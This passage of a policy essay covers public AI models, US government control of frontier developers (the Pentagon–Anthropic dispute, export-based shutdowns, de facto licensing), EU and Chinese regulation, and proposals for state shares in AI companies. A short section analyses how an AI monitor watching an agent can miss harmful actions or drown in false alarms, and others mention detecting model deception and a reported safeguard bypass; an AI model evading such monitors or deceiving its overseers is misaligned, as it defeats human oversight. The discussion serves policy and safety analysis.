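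Publishing the weights also doesn't give most people a working chatbot. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for others and nobody can easily exclude anyone. Weights posted on the internet fit this definition, but using them to answer questions doesn't, because every answer takes time on a chip that somebody has to buy and power. Tan and colleagues therefore call frontier models "impure public goods" and compare them to an enormous library whose books are free, but where nobody can find anything without hiring a guide.

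The guide's bill can be roughly estimated from the computation it would need. A model takes about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, so one with 70 billion weights, like Apertus, needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose each user uses 20,000 tokens a day, on chips that run at a tenth of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

| | One-time training | Serving 1 million users | Serving 100 million users |
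|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-sized model | $9 million | $6 million a year | $570 million a year |

(The training figure assumes the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, which is easier in training than in conversation. It leaves out staff and failed experiments.)

Serving a hundred million users for a week would cost more than the training run. A model that used a trillion weights per token would cost about $8 billion a year to serve to the same people, nearly as much as the National Science Foundation's whole budget. Research agencies are used to paying for projects that end, and Tan and colleagues point out that much less research money is available for running models than for training them. The government could charge users or ration their use. Charging would make the service more like commercial ones, so a free basic allowance with fees for heavy use seems the most natural compromise.

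### Pay, politics and waste

Lockwood, a former government contractor who now works in AI infrastructure, thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal had imagined "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls this absurd, because leading AI researchers would have to earn more than the American president, and the best ones also want fast decisions and capable colleagues. The departures from Ai2 support his view, since Microsoft hired several of its researchers even though they had a clear mission and a good reputation there.

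Lockwood also argues that when Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre's expensive chips would sit idle for days or weeks, which no company's shareholders would tolerate. But his own experience suggests a remedy. When this happened during his time in government work, he was employed by a contractor, which kept paying him. He also praises the Department of Energy's use of contractors to run its laboratories. A public model run by a university or contractor on a multi-year grant would avoid much of this trouble, though it would still have to compete with Microsoft for staff.

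The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) makes a broader attack, in response to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a public option. Its writer, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts that politicians would put data centres in the districts of powerful legislators and load the project with rules about union labour and American equipment. He also points to the disastrous launch of Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. These are fair warnings about a large federal building programme, but they hardly apply to Apertus, whose main training run would have cost around $9 million at commercial chip prices and needed no new data centre.

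His point about political control applies to cheap models too. Someone has to decide which sources a model relies on, and a new administration might prefer different newspapers from the last one. Publishing the data and every change to it would let journalists catch this, but would not necessarily prevent it. Competition helps people who use the public chatbot by choice, since they can leave, but not someone whose benefits claim the government processes with its own model. The strongest safeguards should therefore apply to the government's use of AI in official decisions, whoever built the model.

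Tan and colleagues answer the charge that governments are incompetent by listing public successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Lockwood responds to such lists by arguing that governments innovate well when nobody can make money from the result, as with the Moon landings, whereas AI is already profitable. That argument seems right for chatbots and coding tools, but it is much less convincing for work on minority languages or the study of how models learn, which is roughly what the public and nonprofit builders have done.

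### Does a public model have to lead?

Nighohossian expects a government model to be obsolete before it is finished. The record so far supports a weaker claim. Every model in the table was behind the commercial leaders when it was released and has fallen further behind since.

The usual reply is that a public model can be useful without leading the field. Schneier argued in 2023 that wider access would be worth some loss of quality. Vincent and colleagues, more cautiously, call irrelevance perhaps the biggest risk of public AI, but think that even an unpopular model could train officials, support science and help set technical standards. A regulator who has helped to train a model will probably ask a company better questions. Translating a tax form or teaching students how neural networks work doesn't require the best model, and lagging models get better at such tasks every year. But users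 compare a public chatbot with what OpenAI currently offers for free.

This reply covers most of what supporters want, but only partly covers safety. Some safety research works well on small models. If someone finds a way to detect deception in Olmicro, others can test it on larger models, and Olmicro's open checkpoints make finding one much easier. But dangerous abilities have to be measured on the newest model, because tests on one that lags a year behind don't show what the newest can do. For example, an inspector would have to test Mythos itself to learn whether it can break into a power station.

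Sitaraman and Pascal saw this problem and argued that the government needs to build its own frontier models for safety research, and that public employees in a classified building should be the first to encounter any dangerous new ability. Lockwood replied that competing directly with the largest companies is "not tractable, full stop", and that the government should work with them instead. He is clearly right about nonprofits and universities. The US government faces an obstacle that is more political than financial, but its project would still add another competitor to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this usually makes a disaster more likely. The project would also have to give up the openness that made public AI attractive.

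LawZero's plan lies between the two. A monitor has to be accurate, but it doesn't need every skill of the agent it watches, just as an auditor can spot a false invoice without being able to run the business. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, or over 1,100 for each real catch, and most companies would switch it off. A monitor far less capable than the agent will probably miss more harmful actions and raise more false alarms, especially when the agent finds an attack the monitor has never seen.

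Even a very good monitor protects people only if the companies running the agents install it, and LawZero cannot make them. Outside testers likewise depend on companies to give them access to the newest models before release. Companies now give the US government this access voluntarily. A law that required them to do so, and to give independent researchers the same access, would do more for safety at the frontier than another public model that is well behind the leading ones.

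## Government control of private developers

A government can decide who uses a frontier model without training it or owning its developer. It can require developers to report to it, attach conditions to its purchases, or forbid a developer to serve foreigners. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would add such controls step by step as AI became more important to national security. They thought full nationalisation unlikely because American officials favour private enterprise, and because Google and Microsoft are too large to buy and too closely tied to their AI laboratories to be separated from them. They listed thirteen groups of measures, from ordinary regulation to something close to public ownership, and expected officials to achieve their aims by combining a few.

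They were right about the direction but expected change to come more slowly. In 2026 the US government cut off access to two models, delayed the full release of a third and excluded a developer from military work, but it did not take over any company. In their example of moderately strong control, officials act in late 2029, after a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The actual intervention came in June 2026 and concerned an American product already on sale. Control has also been less steady than they expected. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described a period of about a month in which Trump delayed an order on early access to new models, issued a slimmer version, and then restricted Anthropic's newest models.

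The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it includes thirteen groups of measures. Its boldest claim is that the government will stop short of a takeover. One commenter objected that legal and commercial obstacles would do little to prevent one if officials became frightened enough. Officials do not seem to have become that frightened in 2026, so the claim remains untested.

### Six instruments

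The table lists the main instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | A threshold, such as the size of a training run | Facts about training, security and test results | Officials need another power to act on what they learn |
| Testing before release | An agreement or a law | Access to a model before customers get it | Without a law, the developer can refuse |
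| Purchasing terms | A company wants a government contract | Almost any condition on use or security | The company can give up the contract |
| Security clearances | Work with classified information | Background checks, and limits on foreign owners and staff | The company's other work is unaffected |
| Export controls | Technology goes abroad or to a foreigner | A licence for each transfer, with conditions | Using a model remotely may not count as an export |
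| Defense Production Act | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | The company must accept the order and fill it first | It is a poor tool for changing a product |

US President Biden's order of October 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The earlier example of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been just over the threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

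Since 2024, US government testing of AI models before release has depended on agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first agreements gave the government access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. They did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

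Purchasing terms look like a weak form of control when a contract is small relative to the developer's revenue. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was for $200 million, only slightly more than the company took in per day in the third quarter of 2026 (about $184 million). But the government can also tell its other contractors what to use, which affects far more customers. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government has proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys however it wants.

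Clearances can affect who controls a company. If foreigners own or influence a company that wants classified work, the government may require safeguards, and in the strictest cases cleared American citizens vote the foreign owners' shares. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in AI developers to foreign governments would run into these rules. The rules already matter to much of the industry. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

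The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to put national defence orders ahead of other orders. A developer short of chips might have to run the military's jobs while other customers waited. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not supply models without their usual restrictions. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

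### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

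Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed in February 2026. Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two separate laws on 3 March to bar Anthropic's products from the supply chain of his department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic challenged the two bans in different courts.

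Anthropic won in San Francisco in August, when the judge called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

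On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, by two votes to one, in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for officials to fear that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

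The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive and did not dispute Lin's reading that the other law requires one. It held that whether the 2018 Act applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the Act to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

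The department has good reason not to rely on a model that might refuse an order in combat, and a company that can veto particular operations has a say in military decisions that voters did not give it. But the department could have met this concern by buying from another supplier, which it soon did. The majority's reasoning could also apply to every other leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

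Anthropic filed its petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

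### Early access to new models

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up testing of AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

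An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May, after Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the order as a foundation. It argues that a government cannot sensibly regulate dangerous abilities until it can measure them, and that the order creates a test to do this. This is a good point, but the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was harmless to computers but good at designing biological viruses might not be covered.

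Critics object mostly to the secrecy. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* notes that most employees of AI developers have no security clearance, so they could not read the rules that apply to their own work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that a developer has few ways to challenge a decision that its model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the order with the old export rules for encryption, under which officials published the permitted key lengths but kept their assessment methods secret. The 40-bit limit of the 1990s distinguished poorly between civil and military uses, but a company could at least look it up. De Mooy suggests a public threshold for AI, such as an amount of computing, combined with classified tests.

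The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

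### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary access, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it cut off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

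The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn it into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

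The legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can apply such a control to one company by letter, without publishing a regulation, as it had done for chip sales to China. Rozenshtein considers three things the letter might have controlled.

Export law could be applied to the model's weights, which fit it best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault. The law could also be applied to dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack, which could count as controlled information. That would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether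 they work is in dispute. Finally, the law could be applied to any use of the model. It has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to them.

According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the government might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered weights came from a Biden rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025. The government may well have exceeded its powers, but Anthropic complied and the dispute ended before these questions were settled.

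Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that on 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. That agreement matters more than the nineteen-day interruption because it gives the government a lasting say over Anthropic's next models.

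Even a short interruption is expensive when models go out of date quickly. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 19-day interruption takes up about a tenth of the time it has to sell each one, and a six-month lawsuit would end after the model was obsolete. The developer therefore has a strong reason to settle, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a licence

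OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The company objected, saying it did not think such a process should be "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. He says officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and a company that has watched the Anthropic case will hesitate to refuse a request. A compulsory system would require a law, which Congress has not passed. Just Security similarly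 argues that courts would quickly stop officials who tried to require permits without legal authority, but that it is much harder to sue over a request that a company has accepted.

In October, Conner (2026) followed this with *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the national security law website Lawfare. Conner asks which models the secret framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American company might no longer be able to give a foreign safety institute a model to test, and the institute might never learn why.

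The two June cases resembled licensing in that officials decided when each model could reach the public. A proper licence would also have a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a route of appeal, but these cases had none of these. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several more models, and outsiders cannot tell whether these needed the same permission or what the government asked for in return.

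### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to make sure the company fixes any problems.

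The accord imposes no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves. Elon Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

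Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter systems they should not. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

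The auditors could be useful if they see the developers' internal test results, which customers never see. But companies may choose lenient auditors. Ball's plan for private oversight has the same weakness, though it at least required the government to authorise the overseers. The board committees will also vary in strength, because Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each have one man who can elect the whole board. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety committees before the accord, so the main change for them is the auditor. Listed companies that ignored their promises might still face lawsuits from investors.

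### European law and Chinese direction

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure that any developer can check. Providers of such models must test them, protect them and report serious incidents, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

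The fines are small for companies that grow this fast because the law bases them on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 is therefore about $138 million, less than its revenue on an average day in the third quarter. The maximum will be more than ten times higher in 2027. For now, the threat of losing European customers probably matters more than the fines. But the Commission can't use this threat freely, because shutting out the best models would hurt European companies, and the models would remain available everywhere else.

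The Commission depends less on informal pressure than Washington does, but acts more slowly. When Anthropic disclosed Mythos's capabilities in April, the Commission relied on cybersecurity duties already in force and supported a staged release, according to the newsletter techieray. The Commission seems very unlikely to suddenly withdraw a model worldwide.

China directs its developers more thoroughly. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules also require output to reflect "core socialist values". The state gains further influence through financing, since state-backed funds invest in AI companies and local governments help smaller ones pay for computing. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 regulators also told large technology companies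 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

A Chinese developer that displeased officials could therefore lose its permission to operate, its funding and its computing at once, even if the state owned no shares in it. Yet developers have considerable freedom in matters that officials care less about. The 2023 rules cover services for the Chinese public but exempt both research and models unavailable in China. Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies also give away the weights of their best models, which puts those models beyond Beijing's control.

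Conner worries that an American president could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. Chinese officials set such conditions openly, so publishing the rules does not solve the problem by itself. A company also needs a court that might rule against the government, as Judge Lin did.

### Public authority and private efficiency

Government control without ownership has advantages. Investors keep paying for the computing, companies keep competing for staff and customers, and officials step in only where a model could endanger the public. This comes close to the division of work that the theory of incomplete contracts recommends. It also lets officials act quickly. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks said, a procedure that took two months would have been useless. Even critics of the June order accept part of this argument. Conner thinks that the government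 may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had called for the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

The case depends on officials using the power for its stated purpose, and the events of 2026 give mixed evidence that they do. It looks like favouritism that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 even though its relations with the administration were much better, and the Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic throughout. Amazon's warning may also have been sincere, although Amazon sells its own models as well as holding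 a stake in Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot tell whether officials are acting fairly, because the government has published neither its standard nor its evidence. Even fair officials would have no way to prove that they were. The secrecy would also let an unfair official give a political party or a friendly company early access to a new model, as Conner warns. Developers do not know which precautions would satisfy the government, so they have more reason to spend money on lobbyists.

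Responsibility also becomes harder to assign without a written law, under which there would be a document signed by the developer, the government or both. If a model that officials had cleared helped someone shut down a hospital, the developer could say the government had approved the release, and the government could say its review was voluntary and the decision was the company's.

Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary rules for a regulator. De Mooy wants published thresholds, fixed timetables and results that outsiders can understand. Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. Officials could still act quickly under such rules. A law could let them restrict a model immediately but have the restriction lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Under that law, the government would have had to defend its June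 order to a judge before the end of the month. Instead, it lifted the order at the end of the month on terms it had negotiated in private.

Better procedure in the United States would do less to reassure foreigners. At a meeting of leaders in June, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The alternative is often a Chinese model. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably had more to do with price than with the June order. But the American government cannot cut off a company in Singapore from a Chinese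 model it has already downloaded, and each sudden restriction on an American model makes that assurance more valuable.

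## Government shares in AI companies

The US government's controls on AI companies in 2026 gave it a say in their decisions but no share of their profits. Owning shares can give it votes and also let it profit from dividends or from selling the shares at a higher price.

A government's share in a company doesn't always bring both profit and control. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment firm MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic after the shares' first day of trading, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). But like Anthropic's other outside investors, MGX cannot outvote the founders or the trust. In contrast, the US government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto certain decisions but pays it nothing.

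### Half of every company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. The bill would require companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI to pay a one-time tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to a public fund. Someone who owned ten of the original shares would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%.

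The tax would also cover makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so Alphabet and Meta could no longer pay for training with advertising profits.

Raising money would become harder too. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund to keep the government's stake at 50%. If a company sold 1% of itself to new investors, its existing private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 49%. If the government shared the dilution like any other owner, their stake would fall only to 49.5%.

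A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with at most four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

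Half the votes is just short of a majority, but it would usually be enough to win, because the other shareholders seldom all vote the same way. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 82% to 41%. At Anthropic, a special share lets the company's trust elect most of the board. The fund would get half of every class of stock, so the bill, read literally, would make Anthropic issue a second special share. The trust and the commission would then hold one each, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

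Companies and shareholders could challenge the transfer in court, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Much would depend on whether judges accepted the transfer as a tax, since the government has to pay for property it takes.

### OpenAI's offer and the Intel stake

OpenAI had made its own proposal for a Public Wealth Fund in a paper in April. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." AI companies would provide some of the fund's first assets, and the fund would hold a range of investments, according to Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*.

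In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 5% of its shares to the US government through such a fund, and that it wanted other developers to do the same. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). That equals a one-time sum of about $125 for each American. By November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American.

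The reported terms leave open whether the government could vote its shares. This matters to the OpenAI Foundation, which needs other shareholders' support to block the removal of a director. If OpenAI issued new shares for the donation, the foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. With voting shares, the government might help the foundation block a removal or join the majority against it.

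Anthropic has supported public funds with stakes in AI as a general policy. It has also argued for universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. But a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

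President Trump likes the idea but hasn't committed to it. In June he said that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). When TIME later asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He rejected nationalising the leading developers in the same interview, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

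The precedent is the government's August 2025 investment in the chip maker Intel, when it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and no seat on the board. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%, Axios noted, so the stake was worth roughly $44 billion. The paper gain is about $105 for each American. It was a very good investment, but chip shares in general rose strongly over the same period, and the government could easily have picked a worse company.

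Intel is also a poor legal precedent. The government got its shares under a law that subsidises chip making, and no such law covers AI developers. Even a donation would probably need an act of Congress. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but none exists and an executive order cannot create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

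By early December Congress had enacted none of this, and neither the administration nor any leading AI developer had announced a deal. Sanders's bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but Trump could veto a new version.

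| | Claim on profit | Say in decisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and directors | In a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not settled | No agreement announced |
| Intel stake | About 9.9% | No board seat | In government hands since August 2025 |
| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over certain decisions | In force since 2025 |

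### Where the money would come from

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion, or 4.9% of the fund. The bill allows up to 5%, less running costs, so the fund could just about cover the payments if the shares keep their value. Congress would have to approve the payments each year, and could spend the money on housing or health care instead.

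The harder problem is turning shares into cash. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) points out that growing technology companies seldom pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. If share prices also rose by 5% a year, the sales would raise about the same amount each year, but the public's voting power would shrink.

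The bill does not require the fund to sell its shares, and the commission could use its votes to demand dividends instead. But private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend on each share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is about 85% of what the five biggest technology companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, and OpenAI has no profits to distribute.

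OpenAI's offer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the government paid out 5% of a $62.5 billion stake annually, every American would get about $9 a year.

Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on the cheques would lose money. The bill bans using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money, which would be tempting if the public owned half the company.

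### Regulator and shareholder

Critics mainly object that a government with shares in an AI company gains when it approves the company's releases or protects it from rivals. OpenAI's offer became public in early July, while the company was waiting for the administration to approve the wide release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman had first suggested a government stake in early 2025, so the timing may be a coincidence. But if the government had already owned 5% of OpenAI, it would have had a financial interest in approving the release.

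That interest would be fairly small. The government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, an arrangement that the economist Dean Baker, cited by Avi-Yonah, compares to a partnership. If a company pays the full rate, the government gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Owning 5% of the shares would raise that to about 25 cents, and owning half would raise it to just over 60 cents.

A tax applies the same rate to every company. If the government held shares in OpenAI alone, though, it would gain more from a dollar of OpenAI's profit than from a dollar of Anthropic's. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove this bias, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and from free open-weight models.

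The political relationship probably matters more than the four extra cents. Kalash warns that a company could use a small state stake to protect itself from antitrust cases, liability and stricter rules. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

If the government owned half of every AI company, the financial motive to protect their value would also be strong. A safety law that lowered that value by a fifth would reduce a $1,000 cheque to $800, and voters would notice. Officials already feel some of this pressure without owning shares. In November, fear that the new Democratic majorities would slow data-centre construction wiped about $2.5 trillion off US shares in a day, according to CNA's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*.

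Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that the bill defeats its own purpose because directors who vote against profit will shrink the fund. This overstates the problem. The payment would actually be yearly, not monthly, so if delaying a dangerous model lowered the fund's value by 1%, each American would lose about $10 a year, which seems a reasonable price for safety. But the bill does force the public to choose between money and caution, and the Atomic Energy Commission lost public confidence over a milder conflict of duties.

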